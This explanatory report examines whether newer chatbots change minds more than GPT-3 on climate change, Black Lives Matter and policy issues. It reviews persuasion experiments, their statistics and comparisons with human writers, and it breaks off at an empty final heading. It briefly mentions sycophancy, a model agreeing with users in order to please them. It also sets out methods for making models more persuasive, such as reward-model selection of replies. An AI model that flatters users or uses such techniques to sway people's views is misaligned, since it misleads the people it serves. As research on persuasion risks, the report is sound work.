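# Could a more capable conversational AI change more minds than GPT-3 on contested social and scientific questions?

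## What did people's conversations with GPT-3 show?

Conversational AI is software that talks with people in ordinary language. Most of it now runs on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. These models can readily argue for a position, so social scientists have begun to measure whether talking with one changes what people think about contested scientific questions, such as whether humans cause climate change, and social issues, such as racial justice.

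One of the early large studies used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, before ChatGPT. In the winter of 2021–22, more than 3,000 people talked with GPT-3 about either climate change or Black Lives Matter (BLM), the movement against racism and police violence towards Black people. Those who had been least supportive beforehand moved furthest towards support. Chatbots have become far more capable since then and plausibly change more minds too, but this is hard to test because researchers have seldom compared GPT-3 with a newer chatbot in the same experiment. Most comparisons are therefore indirect, and the GPT-3 study does not provide a clear figure to compare with.

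### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, is autoregressive. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next word is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten times more than any comparable model before it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts its training text at 570 gigabytes and describes its predecessor, GPT-2, as more than a hundred times smaller. The extra size made GPT-3 usable for jobs nobody had trained it for. A user described the job in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model wrote what would plausibly come next. One such job is conversation, in which a program gives the model the transcript so far and the model writes the next line.

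GPT-3 learned to predict Internet text rather than to do what a user wants. One question often follows another on a web page, so a model that imitates web text may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes some of GPT-3's untruthful and toxic output to this mismatch.

The remedy was post-training, which is further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or shapes how it answers. OpenAI did this in three steps. First, people wrote examples of good replies, and the model trained on them. Second, people ranked several of the model's replies to the same request, and another model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Third, the language model produced replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more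 likely. These steps took less than 2% of the computation and data used in the original training. Even so, OpenAI's raters preferred the output of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original model with 175 billion.

The conversation study used a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-001. *Models*, a catalogue kept by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists it as a model with additional training on human-written demonstrations. The catalogue mentions reinforcement learning with reward models only for a later release, text-davinci-003. Participants therefore talked to a model that was better at following requests than the original 2020 version, a raw text predictor, but much less refined than ChatGPT.

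Outside researchers can no longer run text-davinci-001, the GPT-3 model used in the study. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* listed it among the older models that developers had to replace by January 4, 2024. The study was published in a journal that month.

### The conversations and the two surveys

*A critical appraisal of equity in conversational AI*, a 2022 preprint by Kaiping Chen, Anqi Shao, Jirayu Burapacheep and Yixuan Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examined whether GPT-3 served people equally well whatever their race, gender, education, first language or opinions. *Scientific Reports* published the journal version in 2024. Persuasion was one of several outcomes. The preprint called it "knowledge gain", although the researchers measured a change in attitude.

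The researchers recruited 4,240 people between December 2021 and February 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped anyone who failed the attention checks or stayed wholly off topic, which left 3,290. They randomly assigned each participant to climate change or BLM, then surveyed them on that topic. The climate survey covered whether climate change is real, whether human activity causes it and whether its effects are bad. The BLM survey covered whether participants supported the movement and thought it necessary. Answers ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more support.

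Participants then chatted with GPT-3 for 6 to 12 rounds, for a total of 26,211 rounds across the study, or about eight per person. The researchers did not steer the bot towards either topic, so participants had to raise it themselves. Afterwards, participants answered the same attitude questions and rated how natural, friendly and smart the bot was. They also said whether they had enjoyed the chat, whether they had learned anything, and whether they would continue chatting or recommend the bot.

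Chen and colleagues split their sample in several ways. The relevant one here separates the *opinion minority*, the quarter of participants least supportive of climate science or of BLM, from the other three quarters. The label can be slightly misleading. They note that average agreement with climate science in the sample was high, so the bottom quarter probably included lukewarm believers as well as outright deniers.

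The opinion minority liked GPT-3 less than everyone else did on almost every measure, but shifted more towards support. The figures below, from the journal version, are the differences between the two groups.

| Opinion minority compared with the rest (points, 1 to 5 scale) | Climate change | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the bot | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Satisfaction with the talk | −0.42 | −0.54 |
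| Wish to continue | −0.61 | −0.91 |
| Willingness to recommend | −0.69 | −0.94 |
| Change in attitude towards support | +0.20 | +0.12 |

Compared with graduates, people without a bachelor's degree also rated the climate conversations worse, and their attitudes on climate also shifted slightly more, by 0.07 points. Education made no detectable difference to attitude change on BLM. User experience did not differ significantly between men and women, or between white and non-white participants.

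GPT-3 also wrote differently on the two topics. It was more likely to cite external links when talking to climate skeptics. On BLM, it tended to give people in the opinion minority a statement of preference without reasons, and one typical reply called the subject "a matter we truly disagree on". The study cannot show whether citing evidence caused the larger shift on climate, because the researchers did not vary the amount of evidence within a topic, and climate change and BLM differ in many other ways. GPT-3 used more negative language with the BLM opinion minority, but this is just as hard to interpret. A model that continues a transcript tends to echo what is already there, and the researchers suggest that hostile messages may have drawn hostile replies.

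### How large is a gap of 0.20?

A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so the climate gap of 0.20 is 0.20 / 4 = 5% of the scale, and the BLM gap of 0.12 is 3%. The journal version puts the climate gap at "nearly 6%" and the preprint puts the same 0.20 at "nearly 4%", but 5% is the figure to use. Dividing by five, the highest mark on the scale, gives the lower figure, and the scale's length doesn't explain the higher one.

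The 5%, a gap of 0.20, is the difference between how far the two groups moved, so it doesn't show how far either one moved. If the majority rose by 0.05, the opinion minority rose by 0.25, but if the majority slipped by 0.15, the minority rose by only 0.05. The university's news release, *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter* (Barncard, 2024), confused this gap with the minority's own movement when it reported that the least supportive people "moved a combined 6% closer to the supportive end". According to the paper, the majority also became more supportive, so the minority may well have moved by more than 0.20. The 0.20 is also an adjusted estimate, from a regression that held constant several other traits, including the emotional tone of what each participant typed. That tone may partly result from the chat itself, which makes adjusting for it hard to interpret.

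In an interview published as *Is generative AI biased?*, Chen said that the skeptics were more supportive of the climate cause than before, but still did not really support it.

### Why the shift may not be persuasion

GPT-3 had no instructions to persuade anyone and no assigned position, and it often said little of substance. The study is therefore evidence about what happens when people chat with a language model about a divisive subject, but it gives little idea of how persuasive GPT-3 could have been if asked to make a case. Most later experiments do instruct the chatbot to persuade, so when a newer one outperforms the GPT-3 of 2021, the instructions may account for some of the difference.

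The paper also reports no control group that answered the same questions twice but chatted about something unrelated in between. Without one, other causes of change between the two surveys could be mistaken for the bot's effect. People who have just spent several minutes typing about climate change may think harder about it than they did at the start, and paid participants may give the answers they think the researchers want. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss either climate change or BLM, so if everyone had answered both sets of questions, each group could have served as the control for the other's topic. However, the paper describes each group as answering questions about its own topic.

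The most serious problem concerns the finding that made the study newsworthy, that the least supportive people changed their views most. A group that researchers pick for its extreme scores will usually score closer to the average the next time, whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose eight people talk to nobody between two surveys. Four have a settled view of 3 on the 1 to 5 scale, and four have a settled view of 4. On any given day, each person is equally likely to answer half a point too high or half a point too low. If each group splits evenly in the first survey, two people answer 2.5, four answer 3.5 and two answer 4.5. The two who answered 2.5 are the least supportive quarter. Their settled view is 3, so their answers will rise by 0.5 on average in the second survey. The two who answered 4.5 will fall by 0.5 on average, and the middle four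 will on average stay where they were. The other six people will therefore fall by 0.17 on average, and the least supportive quarter will gain 0.67 points relative to them even though nobody has changed their mind.

The same thing happens in real data. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) looked at 118 people in the untreated group of a health coaching study, who filled in a questionnaire on their physical health twice, three months apart. Those who started below the national 25th percentile improved by more than 8 points on a 100-point scale, while the rest did not change. If the low scorers had received coaching during those months, their improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of the coaching.

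The likely size of this drift depends on how steady people's answers are. For bell-shaped data, the formula that Linden sets out gives an expected drift of

C × σ × (1 − ρ),

where σ is the spread of the first answers, ρ is the correlation between first and second answers, and C depends on how extreme the chosen group is. For a bottom quarter C is about 1.27. The other three quarters drift the opposite way by a third as much, since the overall average stays put, so the gap between the groups comes to about 1.69 × σ × (1 − ρ).

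Suppose climate attitudes in the GPT-3 study had a spread of 0.8 points. Answers to the different attitude questions were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index that runs up to 1) of 0.86 to 0.88. If people's earlier and later answers were correlated at a similar level, about 0.87, drift alone would produce a gap of 0.18, nearly all of the 0.20. If people remembered what they had ticked a few minutes before and mostly ticked it again, raising the correlation to 0.97, drift would produce a gap of only 0.04. The formula can also underestimate drift when data are lopsided. In Linden's health data it predicted a rise of 3.4 points, but the actual rise was 8.3, and the climate answers in the GPT-3 study leaned heavily towards agreement.

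Newer experiments with proper controls suggest that drift within a single sitting is small. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, admitted only people who believed their chosen theory at or above the midpoint of the scale, which invites the same problem. Yet controls who chatted about an unrelated topic lowered their belief by only 1.40 points on a scale of 0 to 100. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment that measured the same people after five minutes and again about two weeks later. Controls with high or low first ratings showed no significant change after five minutes, but by the follow-up those with high first ratings had moved back towards the middle.

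Participants in the GPT-3 study answered the second survey right after the chat, so these results suggest that some of the 0.20 was a real response to the conversation. We can't tell how much, because neither of the newer studies used the same questions, and a cut at the midpoint selects a less extreme group than the bottom quarter.

The scale's maximum of 5 creates a separate problem. Someone who starts at 4.8 can rise by at most 0.2, while someone who starts at 2 can rise by 3. If the chat had influenced everyone equally, skeptics would still have appeared to move most, because people who were already convinced had little room to raise their scores. So even if GPT-3 did change minds, this result doesn't show that skeptics were easier to persuade.

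About 82% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, roughly double the share among American adults, and all of them were people who do paid tasks online. The researchers warn in their journal article that recruiting this way may limit how far the results apply to other people. On climate, people without degrees moved slightly further than those with degrees, which hints that the study understated how far American adults in general would move, but the difference of 0.07 points is too small to justify adjusting the results.

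The study somewhat eases a long-standing worry among writers on science communication that contradicting skeptics hardens their views. Skeptics reported disliking the conversation with GPT-3, but on average they ended up no further from the scientific view than they began. Confirming this would require a control group, because skeptics' agreement with the scientific view might have risen even without the conversation, which could have hidden a small backlash.

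### What later experiments measure

A *randomized experiment* can solve most of these problems. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. In an example from the GPT-3 period, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023) brought supporters and opponents of gun regulation together in online chats and gave some of them, chosen at random, a GPT-3 writing assistant. The study aimed to improve the conversations rather than change minds. Linden recommends randomization for the drift described above because the drift affects both groups equally, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it.

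In chatbot research, the comparison group often has a *control conversation*, a chat on an unrelated topic. In a climate experiment, the control group might spend the same ten minutes discussing gardening with the same bot. They also type, wait, read replies and answer the survey twice, and miss only the argument about climate.

The *persuasive effect* is the average final attitude of the people the chatbot tried to persuade minus that of the control group. If both groups start at 57 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the persuaded group finishes at 64 and the control group at 60, the persuasive effect is 4. The persuaded group rose by 7, but 3 of those points would have come anyway. Chen and her coauthors measured how much attitudes changed among people who talked with GPT-3, but had no control group for estimating how much they would have changed anyway.

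Effects like this are reported in *percentage points* (pp), which can mean two things. On an attitude scale of 0 to 100, one pp is one point on the scale, so the GPT-3 study's climate gap of 0.20 is 5 pp when rescaled to 0 to 100. On a yes/no measure, one pp is one person in a hundred changing sides, so if 48% of controls and 52% of the group exposed to persuasion would sign a petition, the effect is 4 pp. Average warmth towards a policy can therefore rise by 5 points without anyone changing sides, if everyone becomes slightly less hostile but stays opposed.

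To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how much a group's answers vary. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, an effect of 5 pp is 0.2 SD. If people disagree less and the SD is 10, the same 5 pp is 0.5 SD, a much bigger change relative to their initial differences.

### Facts or agreement

Chen and her coauthors also checked whether expressed support for the cause changed during the conversations. They hand-labeled about 3,100 messages as supportive or not, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to classify the whole set. In the climate chats, about 20% of what participants wrote near the start expressed clear support, compared with about 25% near the end. This rise may not mean that participants changed their minds, because they had to open the subject themselves, often with a question,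 and people who begin by asking may give their opinions later. Chen and her coauthors also report in the preprint that the share of GPT-3's replies directly supporting the climate cause fell slightly as the chats went on.

Both shifts could be larger with a more capable system. A model with better command of the evidence might persuade more skeptics. A model trained to please a company's customers might instead move towards what they already believe, which researchers now call sycophancy. The journal version, written after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, leaves open whether the new models would persuade people with more accurate facts or agree with users in order to keep them.

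## Are more capable models more persuasive?

The developers of later chatbots used far more computation than GPT-3's developers did, found training methods that get more out of each operation, and put much more work into post-training. Any of these changes might make a chatbot more persuasive. Researchers have mostly studied computation, because they can quantify it. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

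### Size and static messages

Early experiments used *static messages*, persuasive texts that people read but can't reply to. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 of these messages, each arguing for a position on one of 10 US policy issues in about 150 to 250 words. Most of the models were openly available, and the researchers gave these the same light post-training so that size would be the main difference between them. They also included Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading commercial models at the time. In April and May 2024, they recruited 25,982 American adults, who read a message from one of the models, a message by a human researcher, or, in the control group, nothing. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the position.

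A model of average size had a persuasive effect of 5.77 percentage points (pp) on the attitude scale. The effect grew by about 0.87 pp with each doubling of the number of parameters, or 2.9 pp with each tenfold increase. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore adds the same 2.9 pp as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, but requires adding ten times as many parameters.

In direct comparisons, neither of the two commercial models was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The fitted line predicts that they would be 4.7 percentage points more persuasive than a model of that size, if each has 300 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that figure because the models' real sizes are secret.

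Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models were more persuasive because they were better at completing the basic task. They scored every message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed at this, and models with low scores persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores, so further growth couldn't improve them in this respect, and the researchers expected the persuasiveness of static messages to level off soon. That forecast is plausible but uncertain, because they hadn't planned this analysis in advance and found no evidence that persuasiveness flattened faster than a logarithmic curve as models grew.

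*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) compared three generations of the company's own Claude models on 56 claims about less polarized issues, such as rules for space exploration. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. Among both the small and the large models, each new generation shifted ratings more than the one before.

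Anthropic's comparison had no group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. Its control used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and ratings of those hardly moved. That rules out careless answering as the main cause of the shifts, but people might still exaggerate a change of mind about space policy to please a researcher, even if they wouldn't do so about a plain fact. Such a bias should inflate every model's score about equally, so the ranking of the generations is more trustworthy than the size of any shift. The two 2024 results are compatible because successive generations of Claude differed in training as well as size, while the 24-model experiment tried to isolate size.

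### The *Levers* experiments

A conversation may demand more of a model than a short text does, because the model has to understand objections and find relevant replies over several rounds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations with 19 models on 707 British political issues, in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025.

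The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant rated three statements about one issue on a scale of 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged messages with a chatbot for 2 to 10 turns and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The chatbot was told to argue for an assigned position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. The researchers also randomly assigned the model each participant talked to. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

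The three samples total 76,977. An online summary of the version in the journal *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357 participants, probably because it counts each person once, even if they joined more than one experiment.

Conversation with a model persuaded people more than a static 200-word message from the same model. The advantage was 2.94 percentage points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 percentage points (52%) for GPT-4.5. The ceiling that the 2024 experiment predicted for static messages therefore may not apply to chatbots.

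Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59 pp gain in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The cleanest evidence comes from the open models, which Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained identically on 100,000 example conversations, so differences in post-training can't explain the trend among them. Their gain was 1.83 pp per tenfold increase. The largest, Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, took about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, which had half a billion. At that rate, the difference between them would be about 6.8 pp.

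Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, persuasiveness rose by only an estimated 0.32 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Knowing a commercial model's compute therefore gives little help in predicting how persuasive it is, though the interval is too wide to rule out a benefit from scale.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Persuasive effect (pp, 0 to 100 scale) |
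|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 (from xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |

Grok 3 probably took twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o, yet it was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. As far as outsiders know, the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in post-training. In a direct test in the third experiment, the newer version was more persuasive by 3.50 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between the figures in the table. A developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.50 points from scale, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

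OpenAI has not explained what it changed in GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the experiment which part of the post-training caused the difference. But the newer version made many more factual claims when told to argue from evidence.

### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o to be a useful assistant, and there is no sign that it aimed to make the model persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models explicitly to persuade. In their simpler method, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

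Their other method used a reward model that predicted how far listeners would change their minds, rather than which replies raters preferred. The researchers built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations with known outcomes. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's own parameters did not change.

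A reward model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose the 12 replies differ in their true effect on the listener, with a standard deviation of *s*, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with those true effects. For bell-shaped data, choosing the top-scoring reply gains on average about

1.63 × *r* × *s*

over choosing at random. If *s* is 1 pp and *r* is only 0.2, the gain is 0.33 pp per turn. Over seven turns that would come to 2.3 pp, if the gains simply add up. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to what happened. On average, the reward model made the open models 2.32 pp more persuasive.

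The persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a University of Oxford news release (2025), Hackenburg concluded that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

However, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was still well ahead, at 11.76 pp. The small model also relied on a large one, a specially trained copy of GPT-4o that chose every reply. Running the whole system on a laptop would require a much smaller reward model, which the experiment did not test. The training data were also expensive, because each example required a real person to talk with a chatbot and report their opinion before and after.

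Commercial models gained much less from the same treatment, 0.63 pp on average over two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies (a small *s* in the formula above), which leaves the reward model little to choose between. They also note that all the candidates in a conversation followed the same strategy. The reward model might have achieved more if it could have chosen between, say, a story and a list of evidence.

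To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be under the best conditions, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, instructions, personalization and post-training would work best. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the persuasive effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, it was 26.5 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. Each prediction came from data that excluded the conversation in question, which guards against selecting conversations that happened to go well. The 500 conversations are a small part of the total and mix several combinations, so 15.9 pp is a guide to what the methods of early 2025 could achieve, not the measured effect of one chatbot.

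### From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

The slope from these experiments gives one way to estimate how much more persuasive chatbots have become since GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues use 2.1 × 10²⁶. The calculation is then

2.1 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 670 times as much compute

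log₁₀(670) ≈ 2.83 tenfold increases

2.83 × 1.59 pp ≈ 4.5 pp.

Replacing 1.59 with the ends of the slope's 95% interval gives a range of 3.0 to 6.0 pp. Since GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.51 pp, the central estimate would put the effect of a GPT-3 chatbot instructed to persuade at about 6 pp. This figure is unrelated to the 5 pp gap between skeptics and other participants in the GPT-3 study.

The 4.5 pp is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. GPT-4.5 is a commercial model, and among those the slope was 0.32 pp, which would make the whole gain 0.9 pp. Its compute is also uncertain, because the figure is an outside estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, based on what industry insiders have said. However, doubling the compute adds only 0.5 pp to the result.

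A larger problem is that GPT-3 was inefficient by later standards. Qwen1.5-14B, one of the open models in the experiments, took almost the same compute to train, 3.4 × 10²³ operations. But its developer, Alibaba, trained a model with a twelfth of GPT-3's parameters on about thirteen times as much text, and could draw on nearly four years of further research. The fitted line estimates how persuasive newer models like this are when trained with GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 itself would probably have been less persuasive, which would make the gap wider than 4.5 percentage points.

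### Compute and capability

The algorithmic progress made between GPT-3 and Qwen1.5 has continued since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines algorithmic progress as improvements in algorithms, data and training techniques that let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, thinks it has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

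That is less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. Predictions based on compute alone would place these newer models at least half a percentage point below GPT-4.5 in persuasiveness. The 1.59 pp slope may well be a fair description of the models in the *Levers* experiments, but it leaves out most of what has improved since.

Some of that improvement comes after a model has learned to predict text, through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture this later improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model that works through problems step by step. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general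 capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

General capability therefore seems likely to predict persuasiveness better than compute does. But this has to be tested on people, because much of this later training is practice in mathematics and programming, and a model that becomes better at proving theorems doesn't necessarily become better at changing someone's opinion.

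### The frontier models of 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports such a test, with 19,145 Americans and seven models from four companies. (This Chen is not the lead author of the GPT-3 study.) The conversations were about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The main outcome was a yes/no measure of whether people supported the chatbot's side afterwards. Control participants watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page.

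Claude came first overall and Grok last. The other models' ranking varied a little between issues. The researchers conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase in their political persuasiveness".

The two studies let us check whether more capable models are more persuasive, because the first took place in August 2025 and the second in November, after three of the companies had released much stronger models. The table shows each model's persuasive effect. The August figures are simple averages of the results for the two issues.

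| Company | August 2025 | Effect (pp, yes/no) | November 2025 | Effect (pp, yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.5 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 15.4 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 15.8 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The newer models appeared no more persuasive than the ones they replaced, and Google's appeared less persuasive, but the studies had different designs. In August, every chatbot argued for the tuition policy or against the minimum wage, whatever the participant already thought. In November, participants had to take a side first, and the chatbot always argued against it. The August sample could therefore include undecided people, who needed to shift only slightly to count as supporters, while everyone in the November study had to switch sides.

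Grok 4 appears in both studies, so it can serve as a baseline. Its effect fell by 4 pp although the model was nominally the same, which suggests that the November test was harder. Relative to Grok 4, the newer models improved. Claude's lead grew from 3.4 to 6.9 pp, Gemini's grew by about 1 pp, and OpenAI's model went from 0.4 pp behind to 3.8 pp ahead. These comparisons support the researchers' conclusion better than the raw figures do, but only weakly. Each underlying estimate has a standard error of at least 1 pp, and each change relative to Grok 4 combines the errors of four estimates. Models may also have responded differently to the change in design. Google's models are not directly comparable, because Flash is its line of lighter, cheaper models.

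The ranking within each study is harder to square with the idea that capability makes models more persuasive. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice the earlier score of OpenAI's o3. The next month, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models on immigration and second to last on the minimum wage.

Claude's first place also depends on the prompt. Half the chatbots had an information prompt, which told them to persuade with facts and evidence, and the rest were simply asked to persuade. With the simple request, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 pp and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 17.4 pp. With the information prompt, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 pp and Claude's rose to 20.3 pp. The overall ranking averages the two conditions. Since changing the prompt can nearly halve a model's effect, it makes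 little sense to treat persuasiveness as a fixed property that rises with each release.

Chen, Kalla and Le also argue that their models outperformed campaign advertisements, while an older Claude model had only matched them. The advertisements serve as a common yardstick across studies, as Grok 4 does across these two, so this is some evidence of progress between generations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on more recent models, run with British participants between October 2025 and May 2026. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and two versions of Claude Opus, all given the information prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. In the first two studies, the models' average effect was 13.9 pp on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 10.6 pp for chatbots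 with the information prompt in the *Levers* experiments.

Better models are not the only possible explanation for the 3.3 pp difference. The *Levers* average includes some very small models. The later conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes, and covered only 10 issues, which champion debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Easier issues could account for much of the difference.

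### The missing comparison with GPT-3

No experiment seems to have compared GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 with a model released in 2026. The closest is the second *Levers* experiment, which randomly assigned people to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or one of two Llama models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the cheap model behind the early free version of ChatGPT and, by outside estimates, used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The compute slope predicts that GPT-4.5 would beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 3 percentage points. However, the main text of the *Levers* paper reports no direct test of that difference and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo's result only as one of the points for fitting the line.

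GPT-4o was also tested in the 2026 experiments, so one could estimate the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by adding the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. Both sets of experiments would have to use the same version of GPT-4o. Its August and March versions differed by 3.50 pp, so mixing versions could make the sum wrong by about that much. The two sets of experiments also differed in their issues and conversation length, and a model's lead may depend on both.

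Human writing provides another rough way to compare static messages from GPT-3 and later models. Anthropic describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-3's messages on six contested policies, such as smoking bans, were as persuasive as messages written by people. In the 24-model experiment of 2024, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. If the writers in the two experiments were about equally persuasive, static messages improved little between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The same comparison can't be made for conversations, because the GPT-3 conversation study included no human persuaders.

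## How do chatbots compare with human persuaders?

Researchers have tested both GPT-3 and recent chatbots against people, so human persuaders can be a baseline for comparing systems that nobody has tested side by side. If GPT-3 is exactly as persuasive as an ordinary person, and a newer chatbot beats an ordinary person by 8 percentage points, the newer chatbot should also beat GPT-3 by 8 points.

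This subtraction assumes that the human persuaders in the two experiments were equally skilled, and that the participants were equally easy to persuade on the issues discussed. These assumptions rarely hold exactly. For example, a chatbot will have a smaller lead over a champion debater than over a crowd worker. The method is still better than comparing raw effects from separate experiments, because within each experiment the human and the AI try to persuade similar people on the same issues.

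### GPT-3 against human writers

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested static messages on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. They used text-davinci-002, the version after the GPT-3 model in the conversation study, to generate 50 messages of about 200 words supporting a ban on smoking in public places. They used its successor, a version of GPT-3.5, for messages supporting a ban on assault weapons. They also paid ordinary people who supported each policy to write 50 messages, and promised $100 to the author of the most persuasive one. Control participants read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

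On smoking, GPT-3's messages moved readers' views by 3.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and messages written by people moved them by 3.4 points. On assault weapons, GPT-3.5's messages moved views by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out a lead of much more than 2 points for either the models or the people. A third experiment tested four more policies, including a carbon tax, but had no human writers, so the comparison with people covers only two policies.

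*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared the original 2020 version of GPT-3 with professional propagandists. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia. For each article, they had GPT-3 write three of its own, given a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults, 24.4% of those who had not read an article on the topic agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda.

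On this yes/no measure, GPT-3 trailed the original propaganda by 3.9 percentage points, largely because of a few bad articles. Two of the 18 never made the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, not significantly below the rate for the original propaganda. Better-written instructions helped about as much. Using those instructions and keeping only the best article on each topic raised agreement to 52.7%, but the researchers picked those articles using readers' responses in the same survey, so luck probably inflates that figure.

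GPT-3 moved people by 19 percentage points in the propaganda experiment, but by less than 4 in the smoking experiment. The models were similar, so most of the difference must come from the questions and how they were scored. One propaganda claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Many readers would have had no opinion on this and could believe the article, whereas most people already have a view on smoking bans. Raw effects are therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. GPT-3 did about as well as people or slightly worse in both experiments.

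### GPT-4 and Llama in debates

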